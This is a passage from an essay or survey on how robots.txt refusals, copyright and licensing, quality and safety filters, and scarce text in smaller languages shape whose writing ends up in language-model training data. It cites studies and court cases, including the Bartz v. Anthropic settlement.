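Research on refusals usually treats robots.txt as the owner's decision. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, tested this assumption by comparing sites' robots.txt files with the templates that website platforms and hosting companies write for their customers. In October 2026 he crawled every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain that Common Crawl had recorded that summer, about 3.4 million working sites. Refusals were rare, ranging from 0.70% of German sites to 3.82% of Czech ones. Platform and host defaults accounted for 78% of the Czech refusals, 71% of the Slovak ones and 15% to 20% in each of the other three countries.

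Most of the Czech and Slovak refusals came from one company, the online shop platform Shoptet. In August or September 2026, it began adding a line to its customers' files that permits search and refuses AI training. Shop owners can change the setting, but around 60% of Czech and Slovak shops carry the line. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech refusal rate would drop from 3.82% to 0.84%. When owners have to turn on a refusal themselves, at most 2.1% of a vendor's sites do. Lawenda uses the term "delegated consent" for cases where a platform sets the signal on its users' behalf and it stands unless they change it.

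The absence of a refusal is weak evidence that a website's owner consents to the use of their work. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* surveyed 203 artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Of that group, 75% said they would probably use it after reading a short explanation. Yet on Squarespace, where refusing takes one click, only 17% of 293 artists' websites had done so. Several other hosts popular with artists gave them no way to edit the file. A refusal is also weak evidence that the owner made an informed choice.

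Larger sites are also more likely to refuse. Lawenda found that sites on a popularity list refused 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest. Large publishers have staff to manage their files, while a small site, such as a village choir's, keeps whatever its host supplied. Using a random sample of 10,000 domains from the Slovak registry, he also found that lists taken from Common Crawl miss about a third of refusals, because sites that block CCBot rarely get onto them. Statistics based on Common Crawl's contents therefore probably undercount the site owners who refuse to be included.

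### What refusal costs

Refusing gives owners some control over their work and may improve their bargaining position when they negotiate a licence. It may also reduce their readership. Zhao and Berman (2026), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, followed 30 large news sites up to May 2024 and compared those that blocked AI crawlers with those that hadn't yet or never did. Weekly visits fell by about 7% in the six weeks after a block. A panel that recorded people's browsing showed a similar fall, but its margin of error included zero. The effect was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks, and sites ranked 101st to 500th showed no drop.

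Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned the blocked sites less often. If so, the cause was probably live look-ups rather than training, because a new block takes longer than six weeks to affect a trained model. Publishers seem aware of the difference. In Zhu's data, high-factual outlets restricted a company's training crawler 18 percentage points more often than its search crawler.

The loss to a community is harder to see, and no single owner has much reason to consider it, because one newspaper's withdrawal barely changes a corpus of billions of pages. But if most careful newspapers withdraw, the models of the next few years will learn about those newspapers' cities from other people. How much this matters depends on how many others write about the same things. Facts from the New York Times reach a model through hundreds of other sites. *Infini-News* showed that in a small language,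 one publisher may supply every article in a given month. A single line in that publisher's robots.txt could then remove the whole month's news in that language from the archive.

That publisher has no easy compromise. Blocking CCBot also shuts out researchers and others who use Common Crawl for purposes unrelated to chatbots. Longpre warns about this side effect of the conflict over crawlers in *AI crawler wars threaten to make the web more closed for everyone*. If the publisher blocks only the companies' own crawlers, its text stays in Common Crawl, where the same companies can get it.

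## How copyright and licensing decide which writing is used

A refusal in robots.txt is only a request, but copyright lets authors or publishers sue anyone who copies their work without permission, unless an exception applies. In the United States the main exception is fair use, which judges decide by weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. Whether training counts as fair use affects which works developers can safely use and which writers they have to pay.

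### Levendowski's argument

The legal scholar Amanda Levendowski argued in *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem* (2018) that copyright makes AI systems more biased. Large companies can buy data, sign licences or collect material from their own users. Newcomers can't, so they turn to text that is easy to get and unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, which Levendowski calls "biased, low-friction data".

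Levendowski's main example is a set of 1.6 million emails between employees of Enron, a Texas energy company that collapsed in a fraud investigation. A federal regulator put the emails online in 2003, and researchers have trained software on them ever since, although Enron's staff were not representative of the wider population. Old books are skewed differently, because most works in the American public domain when she wrote dated from before 1923, a period when publishers rarely printed Black, female or gay authors. An assistant trained only on those books would interpret "queer" as a slur or a word for "strange", and would not recognize "LGBTQ". Wikipedia is free to reuse and more recent, but in a 2011 survey only 8.5% of its editors were women.

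She proposed fair use as the remedy, arguing that training gives the copied works a new purpose, draws on them for facts rather than artistry, reasonably requires whole works and does not harm their sales. If courts agreed, anyone could train on recent and more varied writing. Publishers now sell licences for training, which makes the claim about market harm harder to defend. The research company Fast Forward Labs responded to her argument in *Bias mitigation using the copyright doctrine of fair use* (2017). It found the legal case persuasive but the benefits overstated, and saw no reason to expect recent textbooks to be less biased than Wikipedia.

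### What developers did instead

Most of the web text that developers used to train large language models is under copyright, and some developers also trained on pirated books, including the Books3 collection.

This contradicts Levendowski less than it seems to, because her argument depends more on the risk of a lawsuit than on a text's legal status. Copyright protects some of the Enron emails too, but developers used them because nobody expected former employees to sue. The same is true of the pages in Common Crawl that belong to hair salons and rabbit breeders. Her account therefore explains the use of web pages fairly well, but not the use of pirated books, whose authors and publishers had the means to sue and did.

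The case against Anthropic is the furthest advanced. The company downloaded about 7 million copies of books from two pirate libraries and bought and scanned printed books. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that scanning the purchased books and training on them was fair use but that downloading pirated copies was not, according to Writer Beware's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. In a similar case against Meta, the judge also treated training as potentially transformative, the legal term for copying with a new purpose. That case is still active, according to the National Law Review.

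Under these rulings, American developers can for now use recent books fairly safely by buying and scanning them. Anthropic can afford to do this for a very large number of books, but a university laboratory probably can't. Rich companies therefore still have the advantage that worried Levendowski, even after a ruling largely in line with her legal theory.

Wider access also did not bring much variety by itself, since the most common authors in Books3 were still American and British. Ignoring copyright let developers use recent Nigerian novels but gave them no particular reason to look for any.

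### Building a corpus from open licences

Other researchers have tried to avoid unlicensed text altogether. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources. They accepted only works in the public domain and works under licences that let anyone use, change and share them for any purpose. This rules out licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation, so the corpus excludes essays that a blogger shares only for non-commercial use.

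Confirming that a text is open takes work, because people often repost copyrighted material under a free licence they had no right to grant. Kandpal and colleagues call this "license laundering", and they left out several well-known datasets because of it. For web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl releases for Creative Commons notices. A notice may cover only one photograph on a page, so they checked the thousand largest domains by hand and kept only those where everything was open, which left out small sites.

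| Type of text | Gigabytes | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 4,775 | 63% |
| Government and legal documents | 1,172 | 16% |
| Wikis | 528 | 7% |
| Academic papers | 370 | 5% |
| Web pages | 260 | 3% |
| Public-domain books | 244 | 3% |
| Online forums | 165 | 2% |
| Educational and other material | 44 | 1% |

These are the amounts collected, before filtering and reweighting for training. They reflect who has a reason to give writing away. American law puts federal employees' official writing in the public domain. Many scientists publish under open licences because of open-access mandates, and programmers have long shared code. Novelists and journalists usually make a living by selling their work, so few of them appear. Many of the books date from before 1929, so Levendowski's worry about old attitudes applies here too. The training version is almost entirely in English. Common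 Corpus, a similar collection of 7.4 terabytes, covers more languages, but Kandpal and colleagues consider its licensing records less reliable.

To test the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues trained small models of 1.7 billion parameters on equal amounts of text from it and several other corpora. The Common Pile model beat those trained on three other open collections on every test. It also beat the FineWeb model on scientific and scholarly questions, but the FineWeb model did better on most of the other tests, especially those of everyday common sense. The researchers suggest this is because the Common Pile has little text from personal blogs or about hobbies and sports. People write about their own lives in such places and rarely attach an open licence.

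The team also trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each. The first was trained on 1 trillion tokens and beat models with the same training budget, such as Meta's first Llama, on more than half the tests. The second was competitive with Llama 2 after training on 2 trillion tokens, which meant repeating some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than either on most tests. Open text can evidently produce a decent English model, but there isn't enough of it to match the training budgets of newer models. None of these tests measured how well the models portray people who don't publish under open licences.

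### What Norwegian models lose without protected text

Smaller languages have much less open text to use instead of copyrighted work. In late 2023, Norwegian publishers' organizations asked their government for compensation if developers trained on their members' work. The culture ministry asked the National Library for evidence, and the library ran experiments with two universities. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

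The team built two datasets. The base dataset had 40 billion words and left out most of the books and newspapers that publishers control. The extended dataset had 82 billion words, including 26 billion from those books and newspapers. Much of the remaining increase was probably foreign text, which the team added to keep the balance of languages constant. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on each dataset for the same number of steps, then tested both models on 28 Norwegian tasks, including grammar, translation, summaries and general knowledge. They also trained the base model further on nine different selections of protected text. The table gives the main results.

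| Protected text added | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| All of it (the extended model) | +6.73% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | +6.37% |
| Books written in Norwegian, and newspapers | +5.51% |
| Nonfiction books | +3.22% |
| Fiction | −1.40% |

All the models in the table except the extended model were trained for more steps than the base model, which may explain some of their gains. Comparing these models with each other is therefore safer than comparing them with the base model. Newspapers helped about twice as much as nonfiction books, although the newspaper collection had fewer words. Fiction lowered the average score but produced the most varied writing, and de la Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that they had no good tests of storytelling.

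The benefit nearly disappeared when the team started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that either the model had already trained on so much text that more made little difference, or its training data already included similar material. They couldn't tell which, because the company has not disclosed what it used. If the first explanation is right, developers working in other small languages can build on a large foreign model and leave out protected text with little loss. If the second is right, they would still be relying on protected text, but without knowing whose it was.

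The experiments also provide weak evidence for or against Levendowski's claim that more copyrighted text would reduce bias. Among the models trained from scratch, the extended one ranked higher in a combined category for fairness and truthfulness. For the Mistral-based pair, the paper's text places the model with protected material above the one without, but its rankings place it below.

After seeing the results, some rights holders objected to the release of models trained on their newspapers, even though earlier agreements had seemed to allow it. The team removed about 1 billion words, retrained the models and got similar scores. A few publishers can evidently withdraw without much harm to a Norwegian model, but the wider experiment suggests that losing all of them would make it worse. Many languages have no archive like Norway's to license or withhold. Norway's National Library has digitized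 almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the newspapers ever published in the country.

### Who gets licensing money

Licensing money goes mainly to owners of large collections. *Advisory Proposals*, an anonymous briefing, puts Amazon's deal with the New York Times at $20 million to $25 million. OpenAI's early announcements, from 2023 and 2024, included deals with the Associated Press, Germany's Axel Springer, France's Le Monde and Spain's Prisa. These companies publish mostly in languages that web crawls already cover well. Companies can keep deals private, so announcements are an incomplete guide, but the pattern makes commercial sense because negotiating a licence takes lawyers and time even for a small archive, and a newspaper in a small language has little text to sell.

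Licensing money doesn't necessarily reach the writers. In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues point out that publishers and platforms often license work without asking the people who wrote it. When the programming forum Stack Overflow announced such a deal, some users deleted their old answers in protest, and the site banned them.

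### The Bartz settlement

The largest payment so far came from a lawsuit that the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors filed against Anthropic in 2024 over the pirated books. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) limits payment to books that Anthropic downloaded from one of the two pirate libraries and that have an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number. Each book must also have been registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication.

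Only 482,460 works met these conditions, out of about 7 million downloaded copies. Many of those copies were duplicates, so the difference doesn't show how many books the registration rule excluded. One objector, a Professor Bishop, said more than 2 million foreign and unregistered works were excluded, according to AI Law Wiki's *Bartz v Anthropic PBC*.

Foreign authors could qualify, but the rule put them at a disadvantage. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains that authors have copyright without registering and need US registration only to claim statutory damages, sums set by law that don't require proof of loss. A publisher in Milan has little reason to register an Italian novel in the US. Two Italian publishers, Newton Compton and TEA, were among those asking the court to widen the rules. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín rejected all these requests. Authors Alliance's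 *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) notes that people outside the settlement can still bring their own cases, but without statutory damages they might spend far more on lawyers than they could win.

Self-published authors who had registered their copyrights keep the whole settlement payment, while authors with a publisher split it, usually equally. Missing registration was the main reason writers received nothing, according to Writer Beware's *Has the Anthropic Settlement Changed Everything?*. Registering several books together could also reduce the payment. Courthouse News reported the complaint of an author who had registered 40 novels under one number. The settlement counts them as a single work, so it would pay about $3,000 instead of $120,000.

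Some writers lost out because their publishers never registered the copyright for their books, and Macmillan was the only publisher that had agreed to reimburse its authors for this, according to Friedman's *Did your publisher fail to register copyright for your work*. Translators who worked for a flat fee receive nothing from the settlement, and contributors to anthologies probably receive nothing either, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025).

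The judge gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026, by which time owners had claimed 91% of the eligible works. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people then appealed. The official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website scheduled the first payments, about 70% of each award, for the week of 23 November. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they arrived, at $2,203.56 per work. The rest of each award is due after Anthropic makes its final payment into the fund.

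These rules determine who gets paid, which is separate from whose writing shaped the model. An unregistered Italian novel may have influenced Claude as much as a registered American one. The settlement doesn't permit Anthropic to use pirated books in future and requires the company to destroy its pirated copies.

### Consent and the writing nobody would license

Authors argue that a company shouldn't build a commercial product from their work without asking, especially one that may compete with them. They usually can't object in time, because developers rarely disclose which texts they used. Wührl and colleagues add that if writers gain nothing from publishing, they may publish less, and later models will have less good text to learn from. Developers reply that training is fair use. Some compare it to a person learning from books, and others warn that strict rules would help rival countries.

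Another argument for broad permission is that it lets developers use writing by people who would never get a licensing deal. Developers limited to open and licensed text would have plenty of code, official documents and articles from major newspapers, but much less from local forums, personal blogs and defunct magazines whose owners nobody can find. No company would negotiate with each of these writers, so a strict permission rule would exclude most of them, including those who wouldn't mind their work being used.

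This is a good reason to worry about a strict rule, but it doesn't show that broad permission benefits those groups. Developers may still filter out the groups' writing or give it little weight, and the groups may not want the resulting technology. Levendowski cites Nabil Hassein, who argued that Black people wouldn't gain from better facial recognition, given who mostly controls it. She also warns that legal access can be unethical, as when a researcher published data from 70,000 dating profiles. Some communities have responded with their own licences, which set conditions on use.

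Public institutions could also negotiate for many writers at once. Noh (2026), in *The Data We Don't See*, argues that societies that don't digitize and govern their own archives let others choose what to include. Norway's experiments came close to this approach, since the library held the text, the publishers agreed to its use and the government wanted evidence for a payment scheme. But if writers were paid according to their measured effect on a model, the Norwegian results suggest that newspapers would earn the most and novelists might earn nothing, because the tests barely measured what fiction contributes.

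## How quality and safety filters remove some communities' writing

Refusals and copyright keep some text out of training, but developers such as the Olmo 3 team filter out far more themselves. Much of what they remove is spam and boilerplate, but the filters also discard ordinary writing, and they can discard more of it from some communities than from others.

### Three kinds of filter

A blocklist is a list of banned words, and software deletes any document that contains even one of them, whatever the context. The best-known example is from C4, a corpus that Google researchers built from a 2019 Common Crawl release and used to train a model called T5. Their list originally kept rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. Long documents are the most likely to be deleted because they contain more words that could match. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues,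 2021) reports that the list removed 8% of the documents that had passed C4's other filters, but 21% of the text.

A quality classifier instead compares pages with texts that the developer considers good. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The developer collects reference texts, such as Wikipedia articles, and a random sample of ordinary web pages, then trains a small classifier to tell them apart. The classifier gives every page in the crawl a score between 0 and 1, and the developer keeps the pages with the highest scores. OpenAI used a version of this method for GPT-3, Google for PaLM and Meta for the first Llama.

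Let R(x) be the probability of page x among the reference texts and W(x) its probability among ordinary web pages. An ideal classifier gives the page the score

s(x) = R(x) / (R(x) + W(x))

so a page that is three times as probable among the reference texts scores 0.75. Resembling Wikipedia is therefore not enough for a high score. The page must also be unlike most of the web. An account of a family holiday may be well written, but it will probably score low, because the web has a great many of them and Wikipedia has almost none.

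Some developers now filter web text for educational value, as judged by a language model. To make FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face had Meta's Llama 3 grade 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5, as *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) explains. The team then trained a smaller classifier to predict Llama's grades and ran it on the whole corpus. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), 5.4 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens remain with a minimum grade of 2, and only 1.3 trillion with a minimum of 3, the threshold for FineWeb-Edu. Developers still train models on this data, including the one described in *EngGPT2* (2026). Most people don't write web pages to teach, so a lot of personal writing probably falls below the threshold, however good it is.

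### How losses multiply

Developers usually apply several filters in a row, and a moderate difference at each one can become a large difference by the end. Suppose that documents in some dialect make up 1% of a crawl, and that each of two filters keeps 20% of them and 40% of everything else. If d is the dialect's original share, a the proportion of its documents that each filter keeps, and b the proportion of other documents, the share after n filters is

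d′ = daⁿ / [daⁿ + (1 − d)bⁿ]

With these numbers, d′ = 0.0004 / (0.0004 + 0.1584), or about 0.25%, which is a quarter of the dialect's original share. Filtering removed 96% of the dialect's documents and 84% of all others. That difference might not alarm a developer who expected to discard most of the crawl.

The formula assumes that the second filter removes the same proportions as the first. If both filters respond to the same features of a page, the first will already have removed most of the pages the second would remove, so the dialect's share will stay closer to 0.5%, its level after one filter.

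### What C4's blocklist removed

C4's makers meant their list to remove hateful, obscene and sexual text. When Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by subject, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. Words for sexual orientations were more closely associated with removal than words for race or ethnicity. In a sample of 50 documents, the researchers classed 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" as non-offensive or non-sexual. Most of the removals in this sample therefore matched what C4's makers intended, but the list also removed discussions of same-sex marriage and dating.

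The researchers also estimated removal rates by dialect. They used a model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data to link language to the racial make-up of the area where a tweet was posted. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents the model labelled African American English and 32% of those it labelled Hispanic-aligned, but only 6.2% of the white-aligned ones. One likely reason is that the list includes a slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed. Dodge and colleagues advise against using blocklists on web text.

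### What quality classifiers select

In the classic experiment on quality classifiers, Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's 2020 classifier from OpenAI's description. They trained it to distinguish Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText from a random sample of Common Crawl, then used it to score 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. These papers cover similar subjects across the country, and each school's location links its paper to census figures on the surrounding area.

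Articles from larger schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. With other factors held constant, a newspaper's average score was one percentage point higher where home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher. Together, the characteristics of schools and their areas explained 14% of the variation between newspapers. An article's subject could matter much more. Opinion pieces entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and writing in the first or second person ("I" or "you") lowered the score by five points.

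The scores had little to do with other measures of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same, and Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays tended to score below fan fiction. A filter like this would do nothing to offset the loss of careful newspapers that block crawlers.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) covered a much wider range of writers. They found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and used software to extract the owners' interests, occupations and locations from those pages. They then ran six quality filters and four English-language detectors on another page from each site.

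The quality classifiers behaved largely like topic filters. One that used Wikipedia as its reference ranked 33% of pages by self-described sopranos in its top tenth and 20% of pages by people who called themselves "momma" in its bottom tenth. Another, which used GPT-3's mix of reference texts, ranked 33% of home inspectors' pages in its bottom tenth. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations also tended to score slightly lower.

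Some results don't fit the idea that filters favour the powerful. The filters generally kept individuals' pages more often than organizations', partly because many shops publish short pages full of product names. A country's wealth was not significantly related to its pages' scores.

Location had a clearer effect on the language detectors. One detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with East Asia as pages associated with Northern Europe, although every page had already passed another test for English. Some of these pages included a second language, such as Chinese, alongside the English. In other cases, the detector mistook English text full of local names for a foreign language. Asian pages still scored lowest after the researchers allowed for topic and length. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, so they didn't measure how much these losses grow when a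 developer combines filters.

### African American Language in twelve corpora

*Data Caricatures* estimates how much African American Language (AAL) remains in twelve open corpora, using the same tweet-trained model as Dodge and colleagues. It includes FineWeb-Edu as a baseline because strictly educational text is likely to contain very little AAL. The table shows some of the results.

| Corpus | Share of documents labelled AAL |
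|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2, which has little filtering | 0.18% |
| C4 without its blocklist | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

Most of these corpora differ in their sources as well as their filters, but FineWeb-Edu is a filtered version of FineWeb. AAL's share falls from 0.03% in FineWeb to 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which implies that the educational filter kept documents labelled AAL roughly one-thirtieth as often as other documents. The blocklist explains much less of AAL's low share in C4, because AAL would have made up only 0.11% of the corpus even without it.

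The labels are unreliable. Three native speakers of AAL with training in linguistics read 1,054 texts from C4, most of which the model had labelled AAL. The model was wrong most often when it was most confident. The annotators found features of AAL in 45% of the texts it had given a 50% to 60% probability of being AAL, but in only 23% of those it had given 90% or more. Many of the mislabelled texts were lists of search terms or of musicians' names, such as Lil Wayne. The annotators thought that 51% of the texts that did have features of AAL were probably not by native speakers. Some looked machine-generated, and others were companies' social media posts imitating the dialect.

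The true share of AAL in C4 may therefore be less than half the reported share, although the model probably also misses some AAL. The same errors cast doubt on Dodge and colleagues' figure of 42%, because some of the documents the blocklist removed may have been search spam.

They also complicate the most direct test of current filters. *Data Caricatures* compares how 16 language, toxicity and quality filters score documents from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen gave lower average scores to documents labelled AAL than to documents in mainstream English. Two of the three exceptions had used Wikipedia as reference text, which is surprising given how formal Wikipedia is. However, the researchers chose documents with at least an 80% probability of being AAL, and the annotators had confirmed fewer than a third of the C4 texts in that range as AAL. Some filters may therefore have been giving low scores to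 lists of rappers' names, which any developer would want to remove.

Another test avoided this problem by collecting AAL directly from recorded conversations, hip hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations above the lyrics and tweets. This is encouraging because conversations are closest to everyday AAL, but transcripts of them are rare online. The researchers suggest that the choice of sources may affect AAL's share of training text more than filtering does. Many AAL speakers publish in mainstream English, so a corpus with almost no AAL may still contain a good deal of text by Black writers.

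### Text about a group

Safety filters can also remove text about a group, whoever wrote it. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on English pages from a 2024 web crawl and counted how often each filter removed a mention of someone listed in Wikidata, a database connected to Wikipedia. "Post-colonial" in the table refers roughly to people from formerly colonized countries and members of certain ethnic minorities in the West.

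| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier from Dolma | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as reference | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, OpenWebText as reference | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The safety filters removed women more often than men, while the quality classifiers did the reverse. Neither kind of filter consistently removed post-colonial people at higher rates. Part of the safety filters' gender gap follows from their purpose, since the most common occupation among the Western women they removed was pornographic actor. The figures cover only people well known enough to have a Wikipedia page and may not hold for anyone else.

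A related audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), tested how four pretraining filters and three guardrails (programs that check a finished assistant's prompts and answers) handle sentences that mention different groups. C4's blocklist flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people (people who aren't transgender). The guardrails showed similar gaps. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, flagged 38.1% of the transgender mentions and 21.5% of the cisgender ones. Among the other three filters, a list of hateful words flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, and the two classifiers flagged both at nearly the same rate.

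The researchers calculated these percentages only from the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they don't show that filtering removes three quarters of all sentences about transgender people. Calculating the rates this way can also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose a crawl has 1,000 sentences about group A and 1,000 about group B. The filters together flag 100 sentences about A and 200 about B, and the blocklist flags 77 of those about A and 97 of those about B. By the study's method, the blocklist's rate is 77% for A and 48.5% for B, but it removes 7.7% of all the sentences about A and 9.7% of all those about B.

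The reported rates can't establish that the blocklist removes more text about transgender people, though it may well do so, especially since Dodge and colleagues found that it often caught words for sexual orientations. The blocklist also flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central America, a rate so extreme that it may come from a batch of similar pages, such as advertisements.

Stranisci and colleagues also asked annotators whether they would remove the text. The annotators would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. One sentence they would have kept, which Dolma's classifier had flagged, was about how doctors examine warts.

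This is good evidence that the systems flag a lot of harmless text, but the exact rates are uncertain. Only two people annotated the sentences, both linguistics students interning with the research team, and they agreed on 85% of decisions. The researchers also chose the 500 sentences to include extra cases where the filters and guardrails disagreed. Annotators might well want to remove a larger share of the text that every system flags.

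### What filtering does to models

Developers accept losses like these because filtering usually makes models better at the tasks developers measure. Nait Saada and colleagues found that small models' accuracy on school science questions generally rose as the models were trained on more selective samples of the web. According to *The FineWeb Datasets*, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu matched one trained on another open corpus in a broad test of academic knowledge, using roughly a tenth of the text. Without filtering, developers would also pay to train models on a lot of spam.

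The gains from filtering are not uniform. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares FineWeb-Edu with a less selective corpus, using tests of whether one sentence follows from another. The educational text raised accuracy by 5.0 percentage points for a model with 240 million parameters, but lowered it by 4.4 points for one with 1 billion. Nait Saada and colleagues also conclude that these classifiers measure something closer to similarity of style or subject than to general quality. The usual tests are unlikely to contain AAL, as *Data Caricatures* points out, so a developer who chooses filters by test scores would probably not notice if a filter removed it.

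*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that models trained on text filtered for toxicity produce less toxic text but are worse at recognizing it. People who are often the targets of abuse have reasons to want models that avoid producing it and can recognize it. Quality classifiers are a poor substitute for safety filters. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, the Wikipedia-based quality classifier kept about 90% of the sentences that safety filters had flagged.

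None of these audits trained models with and without a filter to test whether filtering makes them work less well for a community. Ziems and colleagues list quality filtering among the causes of models' weaker performance for speakers of non-standard dialects. That explanation is plausible, and the weaker performance is real. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and GPT-5.5 families the same reasoning problems in standard and African American English, and all four families did worse on the African American English version.

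Yang then tested one possible explanation, that software breaks unfamiliar spellings such as "buildin" into awkward tokens. Feeding text to nine open models one character at a time did not consistently reduce the gap. This suggests that the gap comes from something the models learned in training, and a shortage of dialect text may be part of the cause. But Yang also found that the models developers use to rate answers during post-training treat dialects unevenly, so filtering is unlikely to be the only cause.

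### Reducing the disparity

Several recent proposals would make filters less narrow, mostly for technical reasons. *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) argues that relying on a single quality score limits variety and leaves models with uneven abilities. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) proposes a way to select varied text. It corrects an imbalance between prose and computer code, which arose because a popular quality classifier had let through too little code.

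*propella-1* (2026) compares web pages in six European languages that had all been through the same filters, and finds that the pages differ considerably between languages in quality and in how commercial they are. A single threshold may be too strict for some languages and too lenient for others, so the paper recommends setting a separate one for each.

The same idea could work for dialects. If a developer kept the best 20% of the pages in each dialect, instead of the best 20% overall, every dialect would keep its original share. In the invented example, the dialect would stay at 1%. But the developer would first need to identify the dialect, and using the same model as *Data Caricatures* to find AAL would protect a lot of search spam.

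It would be easier for developers to report what their filters remove. Stranisci and colleagues want them to publish each list of banned words with figures on how often it flags text about different groups. Few developers publish anything close to this. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones describe their filters only in general terms. They name Dolma as an exception because its makers checked how their toxicity classifier treated several dialects of English.

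## Why speakers of smaller languages get worse models

A developer who filters English web pages can discard most of them and still have trillions of tokens left. Most other languages have far less text even before filtering. Researchers call a language low-resource if little digital text is available for training, however many people speak it. Models work less well in these languages partly because text is scarce, but also because the available text may be of poor quality and tokenizers may split it into more pieces. Performance also depends on how much of the text developers decide to use in training.

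### Scarce and unreliable text

Speaker numbers are a poor guide to how much text a language has online, as the comparison of Persian and Arabic showed. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) notes that Catalan, Finnish and Swedish count as high-resource languages, while Hausa, with 94 million speakers in Nigeria, does not. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, explain that Tagalog has about 80 million speakers, but the Philippine internet is mostly in English. They put Fijian's share of Common Crawl at 0.0001%, or about 2,000 pages in a release of 2 billion.

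When a language is rare on the web, even a very accurate language detector produces a bad corpus. Suppose a crawl of 1 billion pages contains 1,000 pages in some language, and the detector mistakes one in 10,000 of the other pages for that language. The resulting corpus will have about 100,000 pages in other languages and at most 1,000 in the intended one.

For *Quality at a Glance* (2022), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues had volunteers read samples from 205 single-language collections in five public datasets. At least 15 of the collections had no usable text, and in many others fewer than half the sentences were acceptable. Language detectors have improved since then, but they still have trouble with rare languages.

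Other pages are in the right language but are machine translations. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) concluded that such pages made up a large fraction of all web text in lower-resource languages, mainly because the same sentences appeared in many languages in poor translations. The originals were often low-quality English pages. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) also found poor machine translations in a check of the 300 most common domains for each European language in its data.

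A model trained on machine-translated pages learns an older translation system's mistakes as normal usage. Removing these pages improves the training text but leaves even less of it. A single large publisher, such as a state broadcaster, may then supply much of what remains.

### Tokenizers that split some languages into more pieces

Most tokenizers get their vocabulary from a sample of text. Software repeatedly merges the letters or fragments that most often appear side by side, until the vocabulary reaches a fixed size. If the sample is mainly English, common English words get their own entries, while a Khmer word may have to be split into several fragments.

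*Inherited Weights* (2026) measures the difference with a ratio called the tokenization premium. For a tokenizer τ and a language ℓ, it is

P(ℓ) = N(ℓ) / N(English)

where N is the number of tokens that τ needs for the same content. The study uses 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. With a premium of 2, a customer who pays by the token pays twice as much as an English speaker for the same content, and only half as much content fits into the model's context window. Small differences mean little, because two Brazilian Portuguese translations of the declaration gave premiums of 1.22 and 1.15 with the same tokenizer.

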